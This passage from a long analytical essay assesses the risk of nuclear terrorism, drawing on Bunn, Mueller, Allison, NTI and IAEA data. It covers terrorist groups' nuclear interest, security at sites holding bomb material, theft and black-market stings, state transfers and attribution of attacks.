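Militants from Chechnya and neighboring republics looked into seizing existing weapons. According to the joint assessment, they planned to seize a Russian submarine with nuclear weapons on board and carried out reconnaissance at nuclear weapon storage sites. Bunn notes that Russian officials also reported catching teams studying the transports used to move warheads. None of these groups is known to have raided a storage site or a submarine.

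The militants' threats were mostly radiological. They placed a dangerous radioactive source in a Moscow park as a warning, and NTI, which produces the nuclear security index, notes that they repeatedly threatened to attack nuclear power plants. The source in the park suggests that they wanted such weapons to put pressure on the Russian government during a war over territory.

Bin Laden and fighters in Chechnya each apparently hoped the other could supply weapons of mass destruction. In letters that American forces found in Afghanistan, bin Laden and Ibn al-Khattab, a Saudi commander in Chechnya, discussed joining forces in 1999. Khattab thought he might secretly obtain nuclear weapons from Russia to use as a deterrent, and bin Laden encouraged him to bring them to Afghanistan. Mueller thinks they more likely meant dirty bombs. After Russian troops took Chechnya's capital, a delegation of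 Chechen fighters visited Afghanistan and asked whether they could get any weapons of mass destruction there to smuggle home.

The evidence for the reconnaissance comes largely from Russian officials, whose government was at war with these groups and had reason to portray them as a danger to the world. Retired American officials and generals also endorsed the joint assessment, which makes it somewhat more credible. The assessment gives no reason for the end of the submarine plan. Khattab died in 2002, and by 2011 Russian operations had reduced the groups' ability to manage large and complex projects, though they could still carry out devastating attacks in Moscow.

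### The Islamic State

The Islamic State had advantages that Aum and al-Qaeda lacked. It governed territory with cities and factories, and it could manufacture weapons openly. Bunn points out that its workshops made mortars and shells to precise tolerances, and that its engineers repeatedly built and tested new drones and bombs. It also made and used chemical weapons. In its ideology, a final war against "crusader" armies was coming, and a nuclear weapon would have been an obvious choice for fighting it.

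Islamic State operatives involved in the 2015 Paris attacks secretly monitored the home of a senior official at a Belgian nuclear research site, which held highly enriched uranium as well as radioactive sources. Bunn calls this no more than a hint of nuclear interest. The group may have planned to kidnap the official or his family and force him to hand over material, but it could have been material for a dirty bomb.

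The territory under the Islamic State's control also contained large sources of cobalt-60, an intensely radioactive metal that hospitals use to treat cancer. The group did nothing with them, and the government has since recovered them. This suggests that the group had little interest in dirty bombs or knew little about what was there. It is weaker evidence that the group had no interest in a nuclear weapon. If Mowatt-Larssen is right that al-Qaeda's leaders passed over dirty bombs because they wanted something much larger, the Islamic State's leaders might have done the same.

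No public evidence shows that the group tried to obtain bomb material. Of the four groups, it best supports the intent explanation, because it had engineers and territory to work in but seems to have spent its effort on weapons it could use at once. It lost that territory in the war within a few years, however, so nobody knows what it would have tried next.

### Why most groups never tried

Few other terrorist groups have shown sustained interest in nuclear weapons. *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005), by Charles Ferguson, William Potter and colleagues, examines what a crude bomb would offer four types of group. James Moore of Canada's Department of National Defence sets out their answer in a review essay, *Nuclear Terrorism: Exaggerating the Threat?*

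An apocalyptic group such as Aum might hope to start a nuclear war and end the world. Groups that mix religion and politics, such as al-Qaeda, might see the bomb as the best way to do the most harm to an enemy. For separatists such as the Irish Republican Army or Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, owning a bomb would be more useful than exploding it, because ownership could bring prestige and perhaps international recognition. Single-issue groups, such as violent opponents of abortion or nuclear power, would have little use for one. Ferguson and Potter concluded that al-Qaeda was probably the only network both willing and able to attempt the most extreme form of nuclear terrorism.

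A separatist movement depends on the people it claims to represent for money, shelter and recruits. Killing tens of thousands of civilians would disgust many of them and would hardly persuade a foreign government to recognize the movement as a state. The blast and fallout might also harm the people the movement wanted to liberate. According to the Middle East scholar Fawaz Gerges, whom Mueller cites, even most violent Islamists concentrated on governments in the Muslim world and on Israel. They regarded those who attacked the United States and Europe as reckless adventurers who endangered the whole movement.

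Retaliation matters most to groups with something to lose. Allison put Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, on his list of possible nuclear terrorists, citing its hostility to Israel and the United States and its technical skill. Moore calls it absurd to think that Hezbollah was waiting to carry out a nuclear attack on America. Hezbollah ran services in southern Lebanon and held seats in parliament and the cabinet, all of which a nuclear attack would have put at risk. Moore also points out that in Allison's own scenarios, Hezbollah turns to a bomb mainly to defend itself or its allies, so the United States could lower the danger by not forcing it into that position.

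Familiar weapons are also good enough for most purposes. Ferguson and Potter observe that terrorist groups tend to be conservative and keep to methods they know. A bomb project would demand innovation and individual initiative, which many clandestine organizations discourage, and would occupy their best people for years with nothing to show supporters. Mowatt-Larssen's objection applies here, because al-Qaeda did choose difficult plots for their effect. The preference for easy weapons therefore has exceptions, but even the September 11 hijackers did not have to build a weapon.

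Doubts about success discouraged even the most interested groups. Aum's leaders gave up when they understood the work involved. According to the joint assessment, al-Qaeda and its allies appear to have decided that they could not enrich uranium. Their anthrax project suggests that they were also hedging against the failure of their nuclear effort. No one knows how many groups considered a bomb and quickly dropped the idea, since such decisions seldom leave documents behind.

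That gap affects the whole argument about restraint. Moore criticizes Ferguson and Potter's analysis of motives as largely theoretical because they rarely test it against groups other than Aum and al-Qaeda. The reasons above fit what most groups have done, but those groups would have behaved the same way if they had never thought about nuclear weapons.

### Whether a group with a bomb would use it

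The political scientists Christopher McIntosh and Ian Storey argue that a group with a nuclear weapon might hold it back, though most alarmists assume it would set the weapon off. A group with a single bomb can explode it only once, and would then face an enemy determined to destroy it. If it kept the weapon, it could use the threat to demand concessions or deter an attack. Ferguson and Potter list blackmail and deterrence among the attractions of a bomb for nearly every type of group, and Khattab and bin Laden both named deterrence as the purpose.

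Bunn's figure for delivery and detonation already allows for restraint after acquisition. Halving that figure in his 2006 example, from 0.7 to 0.35, would lower the ten-year risk from 29 percent to about 16 percent. Such restraint could therefore reduce the risk considerably, but it would not by itself make an alarmist's estimate as low as a skeptic's.

A group with a bomb also might not hold back for long. A threat works only if the enemy believes it, and convincing proof would start an enormous search, so the leaders might use the bomb before the police found it. The argument for restraint also assumes that leaders want their organization to survive. That is least certain for an apocalyptic group like Asahara's, since he wanted the war that would follow an attack.

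### Arrests and military pressure

Besides guarding nuclear material, governments have disrupted the groups themselves. Japanese police arrested Aum's leaders after the Tokyo subway attack. The American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 drove al-Qaeda out of the country where it had met the Pakistani scientists and tested explosives. Albright took al-Qaeda's program there seriously, but he judged that the invasion had stopped it at an early stage, and he then rated the chance of an al-Qaeda nuclear attack as low. Mowatt-Larssen considers disruption one likely reason why no attack with weapons of mass destruction followed September 11.

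A third case is less certain. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote that his agency learned in 2002 and 2003 that al-Qaeda leaders in Saudi Arabia were negotiating for three Russian nuclear devices. After American officials warned the Saudi government, its security forces destroyed much of the group's leadership there. Mueller doubts that al-Qaeda had the money to buy the devices, and notes that terrorist attacks in Saudi Arabia in May 2003 had given the Saudis their own reason to act.

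In all three countries, the crackdown was largely a response to attacks with other weapons. Police dismantled Aum because it used sarin, and the United States invaded Afghanistan because of attacks with hijacked airliners. This helps explain why terrorists who want to kill on a large scale find it hard to finish a long project, since their other attacks lead the police or an army to act against them first. But these cases are weak evidence of whether governments would detect a nuclear plot by a group that stayed quiet until its bomb was ready. Aum was still free to attack Tokyo the year after it released nerve gas in Matsumoto.

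Pressure of this kind makes every step harder by taking away time, people and safe places to work, so it doesn't fit neatly under intent, denial or difficulty. Its effect can fade once governments turn to other matters. According to the Harvard Gazette's (2011) report on the joint assessment, the killing of bin Laden that year damaged al-Qaeda's capacity for nuclear terrorism, but the surviving leaders kept their nuclear ambitions. The former intelligence officer Marc Sageman estimated that the organization's core had already shrunk to fewer than 150 people by then. An American drone strike killed Zawahiri in Kabul in 2022.

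### Whether one determined group is enough

Alarmists can accept nearly everything said about restraint and still be worried, because even if a thousand groups have no interest in a nuclear weapon, that doesn't protect against the next one that does. Moore thinks the threat is exaggerated, but he agrees that al-Qaeda's interest alone was enough to make nuclear terrorism a serious concern.

The objection is right about motive, but a determined group still has to succeed at the later steps. Aum had the will, the money and trained scientists, and al-Qaeda had a friendly government, yet neither is known to have obtained even the material for a bomb. RAND concludes from its cases that large resources, including the sanctuary of a state, do not guarantee success. Two failures do not establish that a third group would fail, particularly since neither group worked for long without interruption.

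Governments also cannot reliably identify that group in advance. Aum was little known outside Japan before the subway attack. Bunn notes that a January 2014 threat assessment did not mention the Islamic State, which had seized much of Iraq and Syria by that June.

Official warnings have also overstated the threat. In June 2003 the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years, but no attack came. In 2005 Tom Fingar, the State Department's intelligence chief, said he had seen no persuasive evidence that al-Qaeda had ever had a serious and sustained program to get bomb material. In 2008 a congressional commission that included Allison thought it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction, which could be chemical or biological, somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The National Academies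 committee's 2024 view that more groups probably have a motive is more cautious than either warning and concerns only what groups want. Aum wanted a bomb, but its effort failed for other reasons.

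## How bomb material is guarded, and how it has been stolen

Even a group that wants a bomb as badly as Aum did still has to get the material. NTI cites the working figures of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear programs, which are about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for one explosive device. Bunn notes that this much would easily fit in a briefcase and that its radiation is weak and hard to detect. Defenders know exactly where the material is only until it leaves the building, so he regards security at the source as the best place to stop a plot.

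### What protects a site

Fences, vaults, alarms and armed guards are the visible defenses, and they mainly delay attackers. A site's guards may have to hold out until police or soldiers arrive, and the two forces will work together badly if they have never practiced. Of the 50 countries and areas with bomb material or nuclear facilities, 33 hold joint exercises and only 21 hold them every year, according to NTI (2026). France, which has one of the largest civilian plutonium stocks in the world, does not require such exercises.

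Accounting is meant to show when material is missing. The operator measures what enters and leaves each area, takes stock at intervals and compares the results. This works well at a research reactor, where the staff can count the fuel elements. It is less reliable at a plant that processes material in bulk, because some always sticks in the pipes and no measurement is exact. If a plant handles 8 tons of plutonium a year and measures it to within a tenth of a percent, its books could be off by 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, without any theft. Bunn warns that a large yearly throughput makes it easier for an employee to take small amounts repeatedly without anyone noticing.

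Employees are the hardest threat to guard against, since they are already inside the site and may know how the alarms work. Sites vet them before granting access and may forbid anyone to be alone with the material. Sites also rely on staff to report colleagues' suspicious behavior, but NTI found that only 26 of the 50 countries and areas require this. Bunn observes in his lecture slides that people do not want to believe a friend at work could betray the organization, and that even obvious warning signs often go unreported.

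A Belgian case involved sabotage at a power station rather than theft of bomb material. In August 2014, someone drained the lubricant from a turbine at the Doel-4 reactor and wrecked it. Estimates of the damage run from about €30 million (NTI) to about $200 million (Bunn). After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible but could not charge anyone. During the investigation, they also learned about a contractor named Ilyass Boughalab, who had passed a security review in 2009 and had access to a vital area. He had left in late 2012 to fight for terrorists in Syria. His allegiance may have changed after the review, and a background check cannot detect later changes.

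No site can withstand every attack, so a government specifies the attackers its operators must be able to defeat. Regulators call this the design basis threat. It might specify how many attackers there are, how well armed they are and whether they have inside help. According to Bunn, simple and cheap upgrades are enough if a site has to stop only one insider or a handful of lightly armed outsiders, but stopping a large, well-trained team or a conspiracy among the staff requires expensive and complex defenses. He adds that nobody knows the upper limit of what a terrorist group could bring, so every government is guessing to some extent. By 2020 most countries with major nuclear activities had set a design basis threat.

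No binding global rule sets how secure bomb material must be. The IAEA publishes guidance, which it is about to revise. A treaty already required countries to protect material in international transport, and an amendment that took effect in 2016 extended that duty to material stored and used at home. But 47 countries have not ratified the amendment, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Security at a given site therefore tends to depend on that country's own rules, which vary.

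### Taking the material away

Governments have also reduced the number of places from which thieves could steal bomb material. In a 2018 article for the journal *PRISM*, Allison counted 52 states with weapons-usable material in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed. The number fell to 38 by 2009 and to 24 by 2016, when the last of the four nuclear security summits that President Barack Obama started in 2010 took place. Since 2004, operators had also closed more than 50 civilian research reactors or converted them from highly enriched uranium to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb. Those reactors mattered because civilian sites are often less heavily guarded than military ones.

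Ukraine is the best argument for removing bomb material. In 2010 it had enough for 15 bombs, at sites that included Sevastopol and Kharkiv. Under pressure and inducements from the United States, its government had removed all of it by 2012. Two years later Russia seized Crimea, including Sevastopol, and armed groups took over government buildings in eastern Ukraine. Allison thinks those groups could have obtained the means to make nuclear bombs if the material had still been there. It is unclear whether any of them would have wanted to, but guards may leave their posts when their government loses control of a city.

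Removal has since stalled. NTI counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of bomb material in 2012. By January 2014 the count was 25, after Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam had eliminated or greatly reduced their stocks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security*, 2014). It was 22 in NTI (2020) and is still 22 in the 2026 index. Bunn had predicted something like this in his lecture, saying that the politically and technically easy removals were mostly complete and that every further step would be harder.

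Finished warheads were consolidated in a similar way after the Soviet collapse, which left some 22,000 tactical weapons spread over most of the new states and another 3,200 strategic ones in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, said in December 1991 that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent, as many as 250 could go astray. With American money and help, the new states sent the tactical weapons back to Russia and eliminated the strategic ones on their soil. Twenty-five years later, Allison wrote, nobody had discovered a loose weapon.

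### Who still watches the rest

*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports the latest count of world stocks, about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 tons of separated plutonium, which is close to the 2024 figures given earlier. The uranium total is slowly shrinking, though several countries are adding to their stocks. Most of the uranium is in weapons or available for them, but about 430 tons of the plutonium are outside weapons use, including 116.8 tons that Britain has declared as civilian, 99.5 tons in France's civilian stock and 44.4 tons that belong to Japan. This plutonium comes largely from reprocessing plants, which create a risk that the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers unnecessary.

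The United States spent two decades helping Russia secure its bomb material. That ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and little of the wider cooperation has survived. Russia stopped carrying out an agreement to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025. The United States ended its own program to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the plutonium to industry. The two governments founded a counterterrorism partnership in 2006 that grew to 89 members, but it paused after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States and Romania built a successor, which Russia, China and India have not joined. New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

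One agreement apparently remains, a 1997 accord on plutonium production reactors that allows the United States to monitor about 15 tons of Russian weapon-grade plutonium. IPFM believes that the accord was still in force at the beginning of 2025 but thinks it unlikely that American inspectors visit. Now that cooperation has ended, outsiders can no longer check security at Russian sites, and Russia alone pays to maintain the equipment. The sites are not necessarily as lax as they were in the early 1990s.

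The situation is worse in Iran. In 2020 Bunn could say that the country had only a small amount of highly enriched reactor fuel, but it has since enriched uranium to as much as 60 percent uranium-235. NTV's Turkish news report *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* (2026) covers a September speech by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, to the agency's general conference. He said the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors and had verified nothing on the ground for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June. For over a year he has warned that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about the 60 percent stock, so it can no longer vouch for where all of it is. In July the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) called the material's fate "as uncertain as ever".

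IAEA inspectors try to detect governments diverting nuclear material, but they do not guard it against thieves. Iran may know exactly where its uranium is, but if some disappeared during the current conflict, nobody outside the country could say how much was missing, or perhaps even that any was.

The 2026 edition of the NTI index reports sharp declines in the scores of both Russia and the United States. Russia lost points mainly because it suspended international cooperation and produced more weapons-usable material. The American score fell further than any country's ever has between editions, chiefly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear sites, has lost some of its independence. According to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*, the median score of countries with bomb material had already fallen for the first time in the 2023 edition,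 by 2.5 points.

NTI compiles these scores from public information about laws, regulations, treaty commitments and political conditions, because governments keep the details of their defenses secret. A low score is a reason to expect trouble later, but it does not show that the guards at any particular site would lose a fight. Also, most American bomb material is at Energy Department sites, which the commission does not regulate. The index is better evidence of weaknesses in the rules. It finds insider-threat programs and staff vetting weak or absent in most countries with material or facilities. Only 12 of the 50 countries and areas require yearly cybersecurity assessments, though computers now run many of the alarms, cameras and inventories.

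### What thieves have taken

The IAEA recorded 4,626 incidents involving lost or stolen radioactive material from 1993 through 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 (8 percent) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68 percent probably were not, and the motive in the remaining 24 percent is unclear. In 2024, governments reported 147 incidents, three of them probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to IAEA (2025).

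These totals are a poor guide to the danger of a nuclear explosion, because the database covers every kind of radioactive material, including sources used in hospitals and factories. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts, more than half of them in transit, with that share rising to nearly 70 percent in the past decade. A thief who takes a parked truck may not know what is in it. Still, the finding suggests that a shipment is easier to rob than a building, which would make moving bomb material a risk in itself.

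Far fewer cases involve material that could be used in a bomb. In 2006 Bunn cited 18 seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium that the governments concerned had confirmed to the IAEA, and wrote that there had been other seizures that governments would not confirm. His 2020 lecture gives about 20 seizures over the previous 25 years, some of them from the same theft. The two counts may not cover the same cases, but they suggest that most of the known thefts happened before 2005, when security in the former Soviet Union was at its worst. Most of the material came from Russia, which also had most of the sites.

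Bunn compares this with the safety standard for reactors. About 300 sites over 25 years make 7,500 site-years, so 20 seizures come to more than one per 400 site-years. The American nuclear safety goal is at most one case of major core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because several seizures may come from a single theft, which would lower the rate, and undiscovered thefts would raise it. His count also doesn't include amounts, and a few grams of plutonium is far too little for a bomb. Even so, every seizure means that the defenses at some site failed.

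Bunn says the known thefts of bomb material involved insiders, and NTI says the same of nearly all documented nuclear thefts and sabotage. When outsiders did the stealing, someone on the staff had helped. After one such theft in Russia, the military prosecutor concluded that "potatoes were guarded better" than the nuclear material. Better accounting, closer supervision and locks that no one person could open would have done more to prevent such thefts than a higher fence.

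Terrorists do not appear to have carried out or ordered any of the confirmed thefts, though what became of the material on the black market is a separate question. Bunn found one possible exception among the attempts. A Russian trial in 2003 revealed that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client who may have had terrorist links. There may have been no plutonium for sale, since the headline of one report Bunn cites calls the people sentenced "plutonium con artists".

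### The weakest site

A country can have excellent security on average and still lose enough uranium for a bomb from its worst-guarded building. Bunn argues that the risk is concentrated at the weakest sites because thieves are more likely to choose them and to succeed there.

An invented example shows how much one weak site can matter. Of 100 sites, 99 are guarded well enough that a theft would succeed 1 percent of the time, and at the other it would succeed half the time. The average is about 1.5 percent, but thieves who know which site is weak will go there and have a 50 percent chance. Even if they find it only one time in five and otherwise pick one of the others, their overall chance is about 11 percent. Making the 99 good sites theft-proof would lower that only to 10 percent, while raising the weak site to their current standard would lower it to 1 percent.

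This is also why total stocks matter so little in Bunn's model. A few dozen kilograms at a neglected research reactor may add more risk than another thousand tons in a well-guarded complex. The number of sites does matter, because having more sites makes it more likely that one is poorly guarded. So does the number of people with access, any of whom might be dishonest. Closing sites reduces both numbers and lets a government spend more on protecting the rest.

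What counts as weak also depends on the neighborhood. Bunn points out that similar buildings in Canada and Pakistan would need very different defenses, because terrorists can operate far more easily in Pakistan. North Korea is the opposite case. In 2018 Allison cited an NTI ranking that placed it among the four least secure countries for nuclear material, along with India, Pakistan and Iran, yet Bunn thought theft there very unlikely, since a police state keeps its small stock under tight control. (Allison worries more that the regime would sell.)

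No single government has a strong incentive to fix the problem. A country that doubts terrorists would attack it has little reason to spend heavily, and even one that takes the threat seriously can't protect itself just by guarding its own material, because terrorists might use uranium stolen from another country. The American programs in the former Soviet Union addressed this by having the country that feared an attack pay to protect material in the countries that held it.

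### What better security would buy

Bunn used his model to estimate the benefit of such programs, starting from the 2006 example, which gave a 29 percent chance of a nuclear attack in ten years. He assumes that upgrades halve the chance that a theft succeeds, to 10 percent for outsiders and 15 percent for insiders. With less new material for sale, the chance of a successful black-market purchase falls from 20 to 12 percent. This drop is proportionally smaller than the one for theft because upgrades can't recover what thieves have already taken. The chance of getting material from a state stays at 5 percent. He also assumes that groups make a fifth fewer attempts because their prospects look worse.

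The chance that an attempt yields material drops from 0.20 to 0.111, and the expected number of attempts in a decade from 6 to 4.8. The chances of making the bomb (0.4) and using it (0.7) stay the same, so each attempt has about a 3.1 percent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in ten years is 14 percent. Adding the three effects one at a time shows where the reduction comes from.

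| Assumption | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|
| Original example | 29% |
| Thefts succeed half as often | 21% |
| Black-market purchases also succeed 40% less often | 17% |
| Groups also make a fifth fewer attempts | 14% |

More than half of the improvement comes directly from making theft harder. The rest depends on how buyers and plotters respond, which is harder to predict. Some of the gain would disappear if terrorists adapted to the stronger defenses, but Bunn thinks upgrades at a few of the most vulnerable sites could cut the chance of theft by much more than half.

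The result also depends on the later steps, which the upgrades do not affect. If a group with stolen material had only a 0.4 percent chance of building a working bomb, as Mueller's even odds at each workshop barrier imply, the same upgrades would lower the ten-year risk from about 0.34 percent to 0.15 percent. The upgrades would still cut the risk by roughly half, but the risk would be about a hundred times smaller to begin with. Skeptics can therefore agree with Bunn that guarding works and still disagree about how much to spend on it.

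### Sites with a watchman and a fence

Bunn wrote in 2006 that some nuclear facilities, particularly research reactors with highly enriched uranium, had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Terrorists had already shown elsewhere that they could defeat such defenses. Yet he found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site or shipment with the clear aim of stealing a weapon or bomb material, which fits the denial explanation badly.

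Terrorists have attacked nuclear sites for reasons other than theft. Armed terrorists once overpowered the guards at a reactor still under construction and held it for an extended period, leaving only when outside forces arrived. The closest thing to a raid for weapons was a 1977 attack on an American base in West Germany that stored nuclear weapons. Some writers believe the attackers were after the weapons, but William Burns, who commanded the base, told Bunn that thieves would have brought a larger and more capable force.

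Bunn's 2006 inputs imply about two raids over fifteen years and only a 16 percent chance of none. He acknowledged that raids seemed an unlikely choice given the record, and in his 2020 version he lowered their share of attempts from 20 to 15 percent.

He suggested three reasons for their absence. Terrorists may not have known which sites held bomb material or how badly guarded they were. They may have expected an open assault to set off a manhunt so intense that they could never finish a bomb. Or they may have been unready to build one and unwilling to reveal their intentions by stealing material they could not yet use.

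If the explanation is ignorance, the record is partly a matter of luck, which can run out as information spreads. Fear of a manhunt would support a broader form of denial, in which the pursuit after a theft deters people whom physical security would not have stopped. That fear would also help explain why insiders appear in nearly every known theft, since an employee can take material without anyone noticing at once. A group that was not ready would be evidence for difficulty. Bunn's count of groups also allows a simpler explanation, that only one or two groups were looking for material at any time and they preferred to buy it.

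The unraided sites rule out the strongest version of denial, in which guards and fences everywhere were all that kept terrorists from bomb material, because those reactors had little security. They don't show that guards are useless. Insiders stole from badly run Russian sites when it was easy, and the known thefts seem to have become rarer as security improved. According to Bunn, by 2020 most countries that had kept bomb material without armed guards had posted some, and the worst weaknesses were essentially gone. A group looking for poorly guarded sites now would find fewer than Aum or al-Qaeda could have found in the 1990s.

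## Why black markets and states have not supplied a bomb

A group that cannot rob a nuclear site can try to buy from someone who has. Bunn calls this an especially common choice, since both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried it. He splits the chance of a successful purchase into the chance that someone gets hold of bomb material and the chance that this person and the buyer then find each other and complete the deal. The seizures show that thieves can get the material. But none of the cases Bunn had reviewed by 2006 appeared to involve a real buyer or a sale close to completion.

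### How a sale fails

Many thieves seem to steal first and look for a customer afterwards. The IAEA (2019) found that most traffickers whose motives it knew wanted money, and that many were amateurs with improvised plans and little technical skill. It describes the demand they hoped to meet as "perceived". A plant worker who has stolen uranium can't advertise it, and anyone he approaches may report him.

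Buyers have trouble verifying what a seller has. Swindlers have passed off worthless goods as bomb material so often that Bunn thought his assumed 20 percent chance of a purchase attempt succeeding might look too high. He expected buyers to get better at spotting fakes, because handheld devices that could confirm highly enriched uranium or plutonium inside a container were already on sale. But these devices can test only the material present, so a seller with a few genuine grams can still claim to have kilograms more elsewhere.

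Each side also has to worry that the other is a killer or a government agent, which a test kit can't detect. In 1994 German police posing as buyers intercepted about 0.4 kilograms of plutonium at Munich airport, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. Bunn wanted intelligence agencies to pose as sellers too, both to catch buyers and to make real traders more afraid of one another. He also proposed rewards and anonymous hotlines, which would give every go-between a reason to inform.

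Drug dealers face a similar problem and solve much of it through repeat business. They start with small deals and go back to people who neither cheated nor arrested them. Someone who has stolen uranium once usually has nothing more to sell, so neither side can build that kind of trust.

### Stings in Moldova and Georgia

Three seizures of highly enriched uranium between 2006 and 2011 show how such deals go wrong. All three were police stings.

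In June 2011, police in Chisinau, the capital of Moldova, arrested a trafficker who was waiting to sell uranium, which he expected to bring in hundreds of thousands of euros. The IAEA reports that officers seized several grams and that three people were convicted. NTI (2013) lists the quantity as one kilogram, which may be the amount the ring claimed to have. Moldovan officials thought that a kilogram was still in criminal hands, probably in another country, according to The Moscow Times' *Officials Say Crime Ring Has Uranium* (2011). A kilogram is about 4 percent of the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

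The Moldovan case may also be an exception to Bunn's finding about buyers, because the ring may have found a buyer who was not a police officer. Investigators were searching for a Russian they believed was the ringleader and a North African man they believed had tried to buy the uranium.

In March 2010 Georgian police seized 18 grams of uranium enriched to 89.4 percent. NTI reports that it came to Tbilisi by train from Yerevan, Armenia. The sellers were Armenian citizens. According to Civil Georgia, the authorities thought the uranium was a sample from a larger stash.

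The 2006 case, also in Georgia, involved weapon-grade uranium. An undercover agent posing as a rich foreign buyer made contact with a Russian seller, according to the Georgian minister's account reported by CBS News. In *100 Grams (and Counting…)*, the journalist Michael Bronner describes a smuggler who carried the uranium in plastic bags in his pocket. The police arrived for the final stage of the operation without any cash and almost lost him.

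The minister, Vano Merabishvili, also said that the smuggling channels began to expand once the police sent in buyers, and that a huge flow of material followed. The police may therefore have encouraged some of the trade that stings uncover, which makes seizures a poor measure of terrorist demand. They are better evidence of supply, since the uranium was real whoever the buyer was.

Investigators have not established how much more stolen material there is. In 2006 Bunn thought that old stolen stock was a small part of the problem, because nuclear workers who had hidden material in the 1990s were now earning a living wage and might never sell what they hadn't sold when they were poor. None of the material seized by then was thought to have been stolen long before. But the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium reads the 2010 and 2011 samples as a sign that some previously stolen material may still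 be for sale. Bunn had allowed for this possibility, since better security at the sites could make old stock more valuable.

The IAEA counted 12 cases of trafficking or malicious use involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium from 1993 to 2018. Most of the seizures were of grams. The last seizure of kilograms was in 1994, according to Physics Today. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, through the end of 2025, confirmed trafficking in all kinds of radioactive material remained rare and mostly opportunistic, although a few cases were better coordinated. Governments report to the IAEA's database voluntarily, so it can miss cases they prefer to keep quiet.

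### The sellers nobody catches

Bunn warned that competent thieves with connections to buyers may be the ones who don't get caught. If so, the seizures would cover only failed attempts, and no real buyers would appear in them even if some existed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a quarter of all sellers had a genuine buyer. If the police caught these sellers as often as the rest, the chance of finding none of them among 20 seizures would be about 0.3 percent. If the police caught them only a tenth as often, the chance would be about 52 percent. A tenfold difference is plausible where police rely on stings, because a seller who already has a customer has no reason to deal with a stranger. The lack of buyers in the known cases is therefore weak evidence about how many sales succeed. The IAEA says the number of successful sales is unknown.

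Even cases that police solve can stay secret. According to The Moscow Times' *Georgia Details Nuke Investigations*, Georgia had carried out 15 nuclear smuggling investigations, six of which its authorities first disclosed to the Associated Press. At least some of the cases involved material that could not be used in a bomb.

This bias has less effect on evidence from the buyers. Japanese police broke up Aum, and American forces searched al-Qaeda's abandoned houses in Afghanistan. Neither the police nor the American forces are known to have found bomb material, so neither group had probably bought enough for a bomb. A group that nobody has searched could still have done so, but it would have needed tens of kilograms of uranium. Buying that in small lots would mean dealing with many sellers, any of whom might be an informer.

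Bunn concluded that if the bias is modest, the difficulty of connecting buyers with sellers is a major barrier. In his 2006 example, the chance of an attack within ten years would fall from 29 percent to 21 percent if purchases never worked and groups did not turn to theft instead. A failed market therefore explains only part of why no terrorist group has built a bomb.

### Why a government would keep its bomb

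A government could solve the buyer's problems because its goods would be genuine and it could supply enough. In 2001 President George W. Bush called rogue states the most likely source of nuclear weapons for terrorists, and this idea was central to the case for invading Iraq. Bunn thinks such a transfer is extremely unlikely in all but a few circumstances. The government would be giving its most powerful weapon to a group it could hardly control. If the group used it against the United States or an ally, investigators would have a substantial chance of tracing it, and retaliation would almost certainly remove the government responsible.

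Before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies likewise agreed unanimously that Baghdad was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless the regime faced imminent destruction or wanted revenge for an attack on it.

Bunn estimated that a terrorist group's request to a state would have a 5 percent chance of success. He knew of no historical evidence that a group had made such a request, although Aum's approaches to Russian officials came close. Even if governments always refused, the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism in his example would fall only from 29 to 28 percent.

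Christine Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds a reason besides fear of punishment for states to withhold nuclear weapons. The weapons bring a state status and influence, and she asks why it would share those with an armed group when it could give conventional weapons and keep the group dependent. She also doubts that terrorists would want to lose their sponsors to the retaliation that would follow a nuclear attack.

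### Tracing the bomb to its source

Political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press tested whether a government that gave terrorists a nuclear bomb could expect to stay anonymous. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of their article, they reason that a leader who didn't fear retaliation would use the bomb himself, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if he expects that no one will trace it back to him.

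Nobody has data on the aftermath of nuclear terrorism, so researchers used conventional attacks to estimate how often attackers are identified. Their database covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013). Investigators identified the attackers in 40 to 45 percent of all cases, depending on how the researchers coded them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) reports a rate of 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people and 73 percent for those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, the rate was 97 percent, or 36 of 37.

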